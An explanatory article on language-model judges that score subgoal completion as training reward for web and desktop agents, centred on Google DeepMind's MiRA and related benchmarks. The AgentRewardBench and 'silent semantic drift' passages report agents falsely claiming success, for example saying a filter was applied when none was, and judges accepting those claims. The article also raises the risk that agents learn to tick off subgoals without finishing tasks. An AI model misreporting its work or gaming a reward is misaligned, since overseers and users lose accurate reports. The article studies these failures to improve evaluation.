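# Language-model judges of subgoal completion as a training reward for agents

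## Why agents are given reward for partial progress

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes behaviour that scored well more likely. Developers use it to train language models to operate websites, phones and desktop programs for a user. These tasks take many steps, but the model usually receives a score only at the end, 1 for success or 0 for failure. To give the model more to learn from, some researchers split each task into subgoals, prompt a second language model to check which subgoals an attempt has completed, and turn the results into extra reward along the way.

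MiRA ("Milestoning your Reinforcement Learning Enhanced Agent"), a method from Google DeepMind, rewards agents for partial progress on web tasks. Wang, Gooding and colleagues introduced it in March 2026 in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Their November 2026 revision is titled *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*.

### One task, from instruction to reward

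In one task from MiRA's appendix, the agent must create a public project named "awesome-llms" on GitLab, a site for hosting software projects, and add the users primer, convexegg and abishek as members.

The *agent* is a language model that acts in an environment, here the website, over many steps. At each step it receives the instruction, a list of its earlier actions and a simplified copy of the current page, in which every clickable element has a number. It outputs one line of code, such as a command to click element 12, and the browser executes it before the next step. The record of one whole attempt, with what the agent saw and did at each step, is a *trajectory*. The agent can see the page but not the server's database, which holds facts that matter to the task, such as whether GitLab really added abishek to the project.

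The *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given what the agent has seen and done so far. Here the policy is the language model, since its weights determine how likely the agent is to click "New project" rather than something else.

A *reward* is a number attached to a step. In MiRA's basic set-up, before any extra reward, the step that achieves the goal earns 1 and every other step earns 0. A *discount factor*, written γ, makes distant rewards count for less: a reward that lies k steps ahead counts γ^k times its face value. Training aims for the policy with the highest average discounted total,

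$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big],$$

where r_t is the reward at step t and H is the limit on the number of steps. MiRA uses γ = 0.9. Its trained agent takes a median of 11 actions per task, so at the first of eleven actions a success at the last one counts 0.9^10, or about 0.35. On a fifty-step task it would count less than 0.01.

Most current agents of this kind learn by policy-gradient methods, according to Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of agents that work through graphical user interfaces (GUIs). The current policy makes a batch of attempts. For each action in them, the training procedure estimates an *advantage*, which is how much better things turned out than expected at that point. It then shifts the model's weights in the direction

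$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid \mathcal{H}_t)\,\hat A_t\Big],$$

where θ stands for the weights, a_t for the action at step t, 𝓗_t for the history up to that step and Â_t for the advantage. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less probable. MiRA fits the probabilities by a form of regression instead, but an estimate of the same kind drives the change. Everything therefore depends on whether the rewards allow a sensible estimate for each individual action.

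### What a single final score leaves out

Suppose the agent attempts the GitLab task twice. In the first attempt, it clicks a wrong link at step 2 and never finds the page for new projects. In the second, it creates the project, makes it public, adds primer and convexegg, and stops without adding abishek. Both attempts score zero. The second contains perhaps ten correct actions, but they receive the same reward as the wrong click in the first.

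*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which actions in a long sequence produced the result. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on the subject, puts typical agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns. Simple methods give every action in a run the same advantage, so one wrong call at turn 3 brings the same penalty on dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter runs. It gets worse in longer runs, where the signal per step becomes both sparser and noisier, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks.

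Despite this difficulty, a final score gives some information about which actions helped. Over many attempts at the same task, helpful actions turn up more often in the successful ones, so they receive a higher reward on average. *The Horizon Gap* also cites work showing that GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares a group of attempts at one task, assigns some credit to individual steps as a side effect, even though it receives only final scores.

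An agent rewarded only for completing a task needs some successes to compare with its failures. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), on an agent that operates a phone, explains that it uses tasks of medium difficulty because tasks that every model solves or every model fails yield no useful gradient. Wang and colleagues train Gemma3-12B, an open model that initially solves 6.4% of their test tasks. If every task had that same chance of success, eight attempts at one task would all fail about 59% of the time. Training first on recorded demonstrations, which is standard practice, raises the model's success rate to 30.9%. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the remaining failures are unlikely to be spread evenly across tasks, and a task the model never solves gives it no success to imitate or compare with its failures.

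### Where web agents fail

Wang and colleagues motivate MiRA with an analysis of how existing agents fail on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, including a forum, a shop and a GitLab installation. The benchmark's own checking rules decided whether each run had failed. A language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, then sorted the failures into four types, following fixed rules in a fixed order:

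- The agent ended the run with an answer that the benchmark judged incorrect.
- The agent got stuck midway, meaning that its last several actions were identical or that it repeated a short sequence of actions and pages.
- The agent made no reasonable attempt. It gave up almost at once, or it reached the right page and did not finish.
- Anything else, such as a system error.

The same analyser also looked for the step where a run went wrong, by comparing the run with successful ones and finding the first action that differed from theirs. In one task, the agent had to find where the television series *The Chair* was filmed. At step 3 it opened the page of a 2007 film with the same title, and it never recovered.

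Getting stuck midway was the most common type, accounting for roughly 42% to 49% of failures across Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemma, and Gemma after training on demonstrations. Because the rules apply in order, an agent that looped for a while and then exited with a wrong answer counts under the first type, so the share of failures that involve looping may be somewhat higher.

Wang and colleagues compared the analyser's labels with human labels on only 40 failures, ten of each type. It agreed on 10 of 10 stuck runs, 10 of 10 wrong endings, 8 of 10 failed attempts and 9 of 10 others. These results are encouraging, but an analyser with a true agreement rate of 75% on one type would still get ten out of ten about once in eighteen tries. The sample also has equal numbers of each type, unlike real failures, so we cannot tell from it how far the 42–49% figure might be off.

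The paper also reports these numbers somewhat loosely. Its introduction says Gemini-2.5-Pro gets stuck in nearly 50% of *trajectories* on WebArena-Lite, a checked subset of 165 tasks. But the model fails 77% of those tasks, so 49% of failures would be only about 38% of trajectories. An appendix gives the demonstration-trained Gemma a stuck rate of about 33%, below the 42–49% range. Changing the denominator from failures to all trajectories would explain this lower figure, since Wang and colleagues report that the model fails 81% of the 812 tasks, and 42% of 81% is 34%. The share of failures is the safer figure to use because the described method produces it directly.

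The analysis supports the view that many failed runs get partway through the task and then stall. Feedback about the middle of a task would at least arrive where these agents go wrong. These data alone are weak evidence that sparse reward causes the looping, because the untuned Gemma also loops and it had no reinforcement learning on these tasks.

### Judges of outcomes and judges of steps

An *outcome judge*, which papers call an outcome reward model, determines only whether the whole task succeeded. MiRA takes its outcome judge from WebRL, an earlier training method for web agents. The judge receives the instruction, the list of actions and the final page, and answers YES or NO. So even the final reward in MiRA's training comes from a language model, although the benchmark has its own rules for checking success.

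Other judges assess progress during a run. A *process reward model* scores individual steps, checking for example whether a line of a proof is correct or a click was sensible. A *subgoal judge* checks intermediate results, such as whether the project exists yet. The distinction matters because an agent can reach a subgoal by an odd route, and can take sensible steps for some time without reaching one. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* uses both kinds of judgement. Its judge counts how many of the necessary subgoals a run reached, and separately rates every action as necessary (+1), harmless but useless (0) or harmful (−1).

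All these judges make mistakes, which can be described with a standard set of measures. The counts below match the percentages that *PROGRM* (2025), a forerunner of MiRA, reports for an outcome judge on 150 test tasks in a phone app.

| | Judge's verdict: success | Judge's verdict: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Run really succeeded | 81 true positives | 7 false negatives |
| Run really failed | 33 false positives | 29 true negatives |

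A *false positive* is a failed run that the judge passes, and a *false negative* is a successful run that it rejects. *Precision* is the share of passed runs that succeeded, here 81/(81+33) = 71%. *Recall* is the share of successful runs that the judge passed, here 81/(81+7) = 92%. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.80, and is low if either is low.

These summary figures can make the judge look better than it is. This judge passed 33 of the 62 runs that failed. In training, each of those 33 would have earned full reward, making the agent more likely to repeat what it had done. Wang and colleagues describe a similar weakness in MiRA's outcome judge, which tends to accept a run that ends on the right page and often misses errors in the final answer.

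Precision, recall and F1 apply to yes/no verdicts. For a judge that outputs a graded score, papers often report *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two successful runs score 1.0 and 0.75, and two failed runs score 0.75 and 0.25. Of the four possible pairs, the successful run scores higher in three and ties in one, so the AUROC is 3.5/4, or 0.875. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a judge could have a high AUROC and still score every run above 0.9, including failed ones.

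### From mathematics problems to websites

Language models were first rewarded for individual reasoning steps on math problems. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) trained two kinds of reward model on grade-school problems. One learned from labels for the final answer, and the other from human labels marking whether the steps so far were correct. When used to pick the best of 96 solutions, they gave similar final-answer error rates, 14.8% and 14.1% respectively. But among solutions with correct final answers, at least 12.4% contained a faulty step when training rewarded the final answer directly, compared with 3.8% for the best method with step-level feedback.

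Step-level labels also improved answers on harder competition problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels for individual steps. A model trained on these labels picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained on final answers, and a controlled comparison on smaller models also favored step-level labels. The study tested only the selection of finished solutions and did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote them. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) added reinforcement learning and replaced the human labels with automatically produced ones. Using these step labels as reward raised the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems.

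These methods reward a step for being correct. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) argued that the reward should instead measure how much the step raises or lowers the chance of a correct final answer, so that a correct step that doesn't change this chance earns nothing.

In mathematics, researchers can estimate the value of a step by restarting from it many times and counting the successes. This is harder with agents because phone apps and websites run slowly and often cannot return to an earlier state, as *PROGRM* (May 2025) points out. Human labels for every click cost too much. *PROGRM* instead trained a model to predict what fraction of a task was complete, and rewarded the agent when the prediction rose. It derived the training labels automatically from actions that successful runs had in common. The agent solved 89 of 150 test tasks, compared with 88 when trained with an outcome judge, and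 93 when the progress labels came from milestones built into the test environment. By February 2026, *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* was matching phone agents' runs against milestones during training, and MiRA followed a month later.

In MiRA, Gemini-2.5-Pro writes a short list of subgoals for each task. The GitLab example has four: open the page for new projects, enter the name and set the visibility to public, finish creating the project, and add the three users. A subgoal judge, also Gemini-2.5-Pro, reviews recorded attempts and marks each subgoal yes or no at every step. A formula converts these *completion marks* into a *progress score* between 0 and 1 for each step. A second model, the *progress predictor*, learns from successful attempts to predict that score from the instruction and the history so far. During training, the agent receives a reward at each step equal to the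 change in predicted progress multiplied by a *shaping weight*, in addition to the usual reward for final success. With a weight of 0.3, a step that moves the prediction from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.03 to the reward. After training, the agent runs without the subgoals, the judges or the predictor.

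## Writing the subgoals and testing whether they track success

Wang and colleagues prompt Gemini-2.5-Pro to write MiRA's subgoals. They explain in the prompt that agents in WebArena solve tasks only by clicking, typing and navigating, never by recalling facts about the outside world. They require exactly four concrete steps and give worked examples. In one example, the task is to create a private GitLab project from the Jekyll template. The four steps are to find the "Create New" option, select the template, enter the name and make the project private, and create the project and check that its home page appears. They then give the new task and a screenshot of the page where the agent will start.

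The researchers prepare two examples for each category of website and shuffle them between prompts, to make Gemini less likely to copy one fixed sequence of steps. They fix the number of subgoals so that each covers a similar share of its task. This works only roughly, since a task of five clicks and a task of thirty both get four subgoals, and some subgoals are much harder than others. Gemini also writes the list before any agent attempts the task, so the list relies on guesses about what the later pages and menus contain.

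### Two lists from MiRA's appendix

Both of these tasks take place on WebArena's copy of the forum site Reddit.

| | Asking about shoes | Liking a user's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Ask in r/sports for running shoes within a budget of $100 | Like all submissions by CameronKelsey in the earthporn forum |
| Subgoal 1 | Open r/sports | Open the earthporn forum |
| Subgoal 2 | Start a new post | Search for posts by CameronKelsey |
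| Subgoal 3 | Write a title and text asking for shoes under $100 | Click "like" on the first post |
| Subgoal 4 | Submit the post | Repeat for all other visible posts |

The list about shoes is good because each subgoal leaves evidence on the page, each depends on the one before, and submitting the post nearly completes the task.

The list about liking posts is a doubtful measure of success. The instruction covers all of the user's submissions, but subgoal 4 covers only the visible ones, which may leave out posts on a later page. If the user has only one post in the forum, subgoal 4 requires nothing. An agent can also reach the posts through the user's profile instead of the forum. In the same appendix, an example of the agent's input format shows an agent on this task clicking the "Submissions" tab of a user profile. A judge that applied the list literally might mark the first two subgoals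 as not done, even though this route can work.

### Requirements for a usable list

Human checking can catch some of these faults. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, a different team, at NVIDIA, built a benchmark of 305 desktop tasks with 2,814 subgoals. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro drafted the lists, and human annotators then checked them against these requirements:

- Every subgoal contributes to the goal, and none is irrelevant or invented.
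- No two subgoals overlap significantly.
- Together, the subgoals cover the whole goal.
- The subgoals follow the order in which the agent must complete them, and each depends on the one before.

The annotators corrected inadequate lists and skipped tasks whose subgoals did not depend on one another. The drafting prompt limits each subgoal to a single objective, so a judge can answer yes or no. The annotators' guidelines give an example: open a presentation, add a slide at the end, change its title to "Closing remarks", and save the file under a new name.

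Some of MiRA's lists would fail the single-objective rule. In the GitLab task with three new members, one subgoal covers both the project's name and its visibility, and another covers all three users. Splitting them would give seven subgoals instead of four. An agent that added only two of the three users would then complete two more subgoals, whereas under MiRA's list it does not complete the last one. But the split would also create a problem, because the agent can add the users in any order. MiRA's fixed number of subgoals rules out such splits, whereas the lists in *OSWorld-Pro* range from 2 to 27 subgoals and average 9.2.

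Correcting every list by hand is practical for a benchmark of a few hundred tasks, but less so for MiRA, which draws its training tasks from a pool of 1,573 machine-written instructions. Wang and colleagues instead tested statistically whether completing the subgoals is associated with success.

### Agreement between subgoals and final success

For this test, Wang and colleagues recorded which subgoals each attempt completed and compared this with whether the attempt succeeded.

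They first examined whether completing every subgoal amounts to success. Treating a complete list as a prediction of success gave a precision of 0.79, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.68. The paper gives no counts, but the smallest whole numbers that produce these figures are the following:

| | Run succeeded | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| All subgoals complete | 38 | 10 |
| At least one subgoal missing | 25 | unknown |

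The precision means that about one in five runs that completed every subgoal still failed. The recall means that 40% of successful runs left at least one subgoal incomplete, so a reward that required every subgoal would miss them.

The second comparison uses partial completion. Each run i receives the score

$$s_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}z_{i,k},$$

where K is the number of subgoals and z_{i,k} is 1 if the run completed subgoal k and 0 if it did not. These scores had an AUROC of 0.84. Given one successful and one failed run, the successful run had completed the larger share of its subgoals 84% of the time, with ties counting as half. The proportion of successful runs also rose with every additional subgoal completed.

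Wang and colleagues also report Kendall's tau, which measures how far two orderings of the same items agree. It runs from −1 for opposite orderings, through 0 for no relation, to 1 for full agreement. Tau was 0.46 (p < 0.001), so chance alone would very rarely produce so strong a relation. The relation looks much weaker by tau than by AUROC, partly because tau is 0 when there is no relation, while the AUROC is 0.5. Tau also cannot reach 1 here, because the subgoal scores rank runs that are tied on the yes/no outcome.

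Wang and colleagues conclude that the subgoals work better as a graded signal than as a strict test of success. The figures support this, but several features of the evaluation limit how far the results apply to training.

The runs came from Gemma3-12B after MiRA training, so the agent had already received rewards based on lists like these. That training may have raised the agreement by steering the agent towards the routes the lists describe, or lowered it by teaching the agent to complete subgoals without finishing the task. The figures also describe an agent at the end of training, whereas the reward has to guide one from the beginning.

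Wang and colleagues explain in the March version that they also used this same validation to revise the prompt repeatedly until they found the best one. Choosing a prompt by its score tends to inflate that score, so a fresh set of runs would give a fairer estimate.

Finally, the test looks only at whole runs, so it does not measure whether a score halfway through a run predicts the result. This matters because MiRA rewards the agent at every step. The last subgoal is also often almost identical to the task, as with "Submit the post", so some agreement between subgoal completion and task success is automatic. But success rises steadily with each additional subgoal completed, which suggests that the earlier ones are informative too.

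### How the results vary with list length and agent

The November version adds a comparison of lists of different lengths, using Gemma3-12B as the agent.

| | 3 subgoals | 4 subgoals | 5 subgoals | 6 subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Recall | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| F1 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

A longer list of subgoals is harder to complete, so a run that completes it is more likely to have succeeded, and precision rises. A successful run also has more chances to miss a subgoal, so recall falls. The AUROC probably rises in part because a longer list allows more distinct scores (seven with six subgoals, compared with four with three), which leaves fewer ties between successful and failed runs.

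Recall fell only from 0.61 to 0.56 when the list doubled from three subgoals to six. If successful runs missed each subgoal independently and at the same rate, recall would have fallen to 0.37, the square of 0.61. The misses therefore probably cluster in certain runs, as they would if some agents succeeded by a route that bypassed several subgoals at once.

Five subgoals did at least as well as four on every measure, but the differences are too small to show which number is better. If 48 runs had complete lists, as in the counts above, the 95% confidence interval for a precision of 0.79 would be about 0.66 to 0.88. Wang and colleagues also measure only agreement with success in this comparison. They do not report how well agents learn from lists of different lengths.

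A further comparison keeps the subgoals and the judge the same and changes the agent that attempts the tasks.

| Agent | F1 | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the trend to stronger agents reaching the intended subgoals more reliably. Precision rises because a subgoal list leaves out some of what a task requires, and a capable agent is more likely to get those parts right as well. After opening the correct invoice, for example, it will usually report the correct total, whereas a weaker agent may misread it. Recall rises because a capable agent is more likely to take the direct route that the list describes, while a weaker one may succeed after a detour that the judge cannot match to the list.

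If this explanation is right, the lists are least reliable for weak agents, which could benefit most from extra reward. The lists would still be far better than chance for Llama, with an AUROC of 0.79.

The table does not prove this, because Gemini-2.5-Pro both wrote the lists and judged the subgoals, and its own attempts may match the lists simply because it tends to take the same routes. It was also not clearly the strongest agent on these tasks. In the paper's main results, it solved 23.0% of WebArena-Lite without further training, compared with 43.0% for Gemma after MiRA training, and the Gemma row in this table repeats the figures for the MiRA-trained agent. Lists written by an unrelated model would help separate the effect of an agent's ability from the effect of its tendency to take the same routes as the model that wrote the lists.

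### How a list can mislead

A successful agent can bypass a subgoal by an unforeseen route, as in the user-profile example. The judge can also overlook a subgoal the agent completed. The recall of 0.60 reflects both kinds of error, so it does not measure the quality of the lists alone.

A subgoal may be impossible to complete even when the task is achievable. One MiRA task asks for the least expensive card holder for a Switch console that holds at least 15 cards, and its second subgoal is to filter the results by capacity. If the shop has no such filter, an agent can still succeed by reading the product descriptions, but it cannot complete the subgoal as written.

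The annotators of *OSWorld-Pro* found similar cases, such as subgoals that required a nonexistent menu option. The researchers kept these tasks to see how agents would react. Only 2.0% of all subgoals were both attempted and impossible, but agents spent an average of 18.8 steps on each, compared with 6.2 on a completed subgoal. By these averages, agents spent about 6% of all their steps on impossible subgoals.

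An early subgoal can also be possible but too hard for the agent. Wang and colleagues note that the agent then gets no extra reward and has only the final score to learn from. They add that the method favours attempts that master the early part of a task, so it does little for an agent that cannot get started.

An agent could complete every subgoal on a list and still get the task wrong. MiRA's list for finding the grand total of an invoice ends with "Identify grand total amount", so an agent could open the right invoice, find the total and still give the wrong figure in its final answer.

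*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure, "silent semantic drift", in which the agent opens the wrong page or changes the wrong setting and then continues with steps that look reasonable. In the paper's analysis of several small agents, a sizable fraction of failed runs ended with the agent declaring the task done.

Their remedy works while the agent is running. When a small classifier detects that the agent appears to have reached a milestone, a stronger model judges whether the steps since the previous milestone advance the task and whether the screen matches what the user asked for. A subgoal list can check for that match only if its subgoals state the user's conditions.

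MiRA uses one model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, to write the training tasks, write the subgoal lists and mark the subgoals. If the model is wrong about how a website works, the same mistake can enter both the lists and the marks, so the marking is unlikely to expose it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies heavily on a proprietary system and may inherit its biases, but they did not test lists written by other models.

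### Fitting the subgoals to the route taken

Another approach is to identify the subgoals after the attempt. Shang, Liu and colleagues argued in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (October 2026) that subgoal lists fixed in advance give too little credit to valid alternative routes and overlook the actions between subgoals. In their method, the language model Qwen3.6-27B reads the instruction and the agent's comments on each step, and divides the attempt into groups of consecutive actions that serve the same purpose. Each group's subgoal describes what the agent was trying to do, even if that was a mistake.

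Qwen writes a reference for each group, because the agent's intentions cannot also serve as the standard of success. The reference describes the result the task requires, the conditions it must meet and a sensible way to get there, which the agent does not have to follow. Qwen then labels each action by whether it worked as intended and how much it contributed to the group's subgoal. A fixed table turns each pair of labels into a score. An action that worked scores 1.0 if it decisively achieved the subgoal, 0.8 if it was useful and efficient, 0.4 if exploratory and 0 if harmful.

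Each group receives a score from the same table for its contribution to the whole task. Qwen revises these scores once it has assessed all the groups. The reward for the action at step t combines its own score with that of its group:

$$r_t=r_t^{\text{action}}\left(0.1+0.9\,r^{\text{group}}\right).$$

A useful action that scores 0.8 keeps that score in a group that scores 1.0. In a redundant group that scores 0.2, its score drops to 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.18), or about 0.22.

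In one spreadsheet task, an agent tried to fill a column automatically, clicked the wrong place and opened another screen. It returned to the spreadsheet and succeeded on the second try. The method put the two tries in separate groups, so the wrong click received no credit for the later success.

Shang and colleagues tested the scores on CUARewardBench, a benchmark in which people have labelled important actions as good or bad. Their method agreed with 81.2% of the labels, while the same Qwen model reached 67.3% and 70.8% with two standard prompts. Grouping by purpose accounts for part of the improvement, since accuracy fell to 75.4% when the whole attempt was treated as one group and to 73.4% when the groups were replaced with fixed windows of five screenshots.

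A harder test, CUAStepBench, requires the method to find every wrong step. The method found 57% of them, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. An agent trained on these scores would lose reward for many acceptable actions.

The researchers also used the scores to train UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open model that operates computers, on tasks in a web browser, a presentation program and a spreadsheet. They standardised the action rewards, gave them half weight, and added them to the usual advantage from final success. On average over three evaluations, the model solved 22.6% of 140 tasks before this training, 30.4% after training on final success alone, and 34.5% after training that added the action rewards.

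The extra 4.1 points are only weak evidence, because repeated evaluations of the same trained model varied with a standard deviation of more than 5 points. On the 65 tasks held out of training, the success rate rose from 6.2% to 9.2%, or about two tasks. None of the training runs used a subgoal list written in advance, so the experiment does not show whether the method trains agents better than MiRA's lists would.

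The method also still depends on the judging model's knowledge. Shang and colleagues examined 65 actions for which Qwen's judgments differed from the human labels. In 27 of them, Qwen lacked knowledge of how the application worked. For example, it treated the Insert menu's "Comment" option as the correct choice when the agent needed "Notes" in the View menu. In another 11, it overrated a group's contribution, for example when the group resized a single layer but the task was to resize the whole image.

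When subgoals are fixed in advance, every attempt at a task faces the same list, so an attempt that completes three of four can be compared with one that completes two. Groups identified afterwards differ in number and content between attempts, so counting them does not measure progress. MiRA needs the same list for every attempt because it bases its progress score on the number of subgoals completed.

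## Asking a language model which subgoals are done, and measuring its errors

The subgoal judge marks which of a task's listed subgoals the agent completed. Wang and colleagues use Gemini-2.5-Pro as MiRA's subgoal judge and give it a few worked examples in its prompt. They print the outcome judge's prompt but not the subgoal judge's, and they do not report how often the subgoal judge agrees with people. Their AUROC of 0.84 measures the combined performance of the subgoal lists and the judge, so it does not show how many of the errors come from the judge. Studies of other judges give a better idea of what errors to expect, though they used other models and mostly other tasks.

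### What the judge sees

A judge can work from the agent's actions, the text of each page, screenshots, the agent's comments on what it is doing, or a mix of these. Each has weaknesses. An action such as "click element 12" means nothing without the page it refers to. Page text includes hidden attributes that a screenshot lacks, but it loses the layout. The agent's comments explain what it was trying to do, but they can be wrong about what happened.

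*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these inputs. Six experts labelled 1,302 attempts by four agents on five web benchmarks, marking whether each attempt succeeded, caused side effects or repeated actions without making progress. A second expert also labelled one agent's WebArena attempts and agreed with the first about success on 89.3% of them. The researchers then asked 12 language-model judges whether the attempts had succeeded.

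The most precise judge, GPT-4o reading the text of the final page, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%, so about three in ten of the attempts it passed had failed. The benchmarks' own checking rules had a higher precision, 83.8%, but a recall of only 55.9%. For example, one rule accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence containing it.

These were outcome judges built on models from 2024 and early 2025, and current models are much stronger, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The comparison of inputs is still useful because it suggests what the judges relied on. It used the small model GPT-4o mini, which always received the agent's actions and reasoning:

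| View of the final page | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Text and screenshot | 62.1% | 81.7% |
| Text only | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Screenshot only | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% |

Removing the final page entirely lowered precision by less than 4 points from the best setting, which suggests that the judge based most of its verdicts on the agent's own account. Adding page text to the screenshot also lowered precision, by 2.4 points, which Lù and colleagues attribute to distraction. This is a small difference on one small model, so it is a weak reason to withhold page text from a stronger model.

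The reported errors fit this explanation. In one attempt, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim, although no filter was active. In a third, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only added it to the cart, but the judge described this as a purchase.

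A judge that relies on the agent's account will overestimate success more for agents that misreport their work. On WebArena, the GPT-4o judge put the success rate of an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL at 52.6%, while the experts put it at 33.3%. For an agent based on Llama 3.3, the judge's estimate was 27.6% and the experts' was 22.4%. The agent changes during training, so a judge that is accurate enough at the start may not be later.

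The agent's comments still help identify which subgoal a step was meant to serve, so a prompt can include them but instruct the judge to decide completion from the page. The judge also needs the page that appears *after* the action, since clicking "Submit" may produce an error message instead of a post.

### How many calls to make

In *OSWorld-Pro* (September 2026), the desktop benchmark with hand-corrected subgoal lists, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA describe three ways to ask a judge which subgoals are done.

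They started with a separate call for every combination of step and subgoal, giving the model one screenshot, the agent's reasoning and its action, and asking for a yes or no. An attempt with 55 steps and 9 subgoals needs 495 calls to establish which subgoal the agent was working on at each step, and more calls to check completion. The calls can run in parallel, but each one lacks the context of the others.

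The second design used one call per step. The prompt listed all the subgoals and showed which ones the earlier steps had targeted. This cut the number of calls to 55, but they had to run in order, so judging took much longer.

The final design sends the whole attempt in a single call and asks the judge to label every step. The judge can then use later pages to interpret earlier ones, for example when a confirmation appears two steps after a click. But some requests contained hundreds of screenshots and reached 500 megabytes, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted them. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about request size, the number of images or context length.

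Wang and colleagues report accuracy only for the final design, so their study does not show how much the single call improved the labels. A single call suits MiRA in principle, because MiRA's judge works from recorded attempts and can use later steps to judge earlier ones. The attempts are also short. In a median attempt, the agent reads a total of about 82,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), compared with 145,000 per attempt in *OSWorld-Pro*. A system that needs the labels while the agent is still working has to judge step by step.

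The single-call prompt also requires the judge to assign each step either to the same subgoal as the previous step or to the next one on the list. This works in *OSWorld-Pro*, where each subgoal depends on the one before, but it would force wrong labels on a task whose subgoals can be completed in any order.

### Completion, progress and feasibility

*OSWorld-Pro* has the most detailed human labels for testing a subgoal judge. It has one recorded attempt for each of its 305 tasks, and the attempts average 55.1 steps. For each step, an annotator recorded four things:

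- which subgoals the step targeted
- whether the targeted subgoal was feasible in that environment
- whether the step made observable progress towards it
- whether the step completed it

This produced 67,264 labels and took more than 5,000 hours of work. A second person labelled each attempt before seeing the first person's labels, and the two then resolved their disagreements. Their initial agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.987 on the target, 0.940 on completion, 0.869 on progress and 0.847 on feasibility.

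The researchers scored the judges by *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". This matters because the annotators marked a completion at only 10.6% of steps. A judge that always answered "no" would be right 89% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be about 47, the average of 94 for "no" and 0 for "yes".

The table gives the results for the three GPT-5.6 models at their highest reasoning effort. The human row compares the two people's independent labels. "Final status" is the percentage of subgoals for which the judge correctly determined whether the agent ever completed them. The cost covers all 305 attempts.

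| | Target | Feasible | Progress | Complete | Final status | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 | 95.6 | – |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | 94.1 | $249.60 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 97.6 | 62.0 | 69.2 | 94.8 | 93.9 | $155.04 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 97.7 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 | 91.2 | $15.45 |

Sol, the best judge overall, came within about 3 points of human performance on completion but was 19 points behind on progress and 30 behind on feasibility. Luna, the cheapest model, was almost as good as Sol on completion but did even worse on progress, with a macro-F1 of only 52.8.

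Wang and colleagues suggest that progress and feasibility are more subjective, and the lower agreement between people supports this. If an agent adds a function to a program but introduces a bug, a judge could defend either answer about progress. Feasibility can be hard to judge because a menu option may seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu. The judges also leaned toward answering "yes" on feasibility. The annotators answered "no" at 15.3% of steps, but Sol did so at only 5.1%. Reasoning strengthened this tendency, since Sol answered "no" at 9.7% of steps without it.

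However, the completion scores are not directly comparable with the others. The researchers scored feasibility only at steps where the judge had identified the right target, progress only where feasibility was also correct, and completion only where progress was correct too. Sol's completion score of 94.3 therefore excludes every step where it judged progress incorrectly, and where it would probably also have had trouble judging completion.

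The labelling rules make the remaining steps easier still, because a step that completes a subgoal always counts as progress. If the judge has correctly found no progress at a step, "not complete" follows. Completion is uncertain only at steps that did make progress, about 60% of the total.

The final-status figures are better evidence because they cover every subgoal. Sol's accuracy was 94.1%, and the human comparison figure was 95.6%. Together, these results favour asking a judge whether a subgoal is complete over asking whether a step made progress.

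Even with 94.1% overall accuracy, the judge could still be wrong often about subgoals that agents attempted but did not finish. These made up only 11.5% of the subgoals. Agents completed 65.3% and never attempted 23.1%, and both of those groups should be fairly easy to judge. *OSWorld-Pro* does not report the judge's false "yes" and false "no" answers separately. If all its errors, 5.9% of subgoals, were false "yes" answers about attempted but unfinished subgoals, the judge would have misjudged about half of that group. The real figure is probably much lower.

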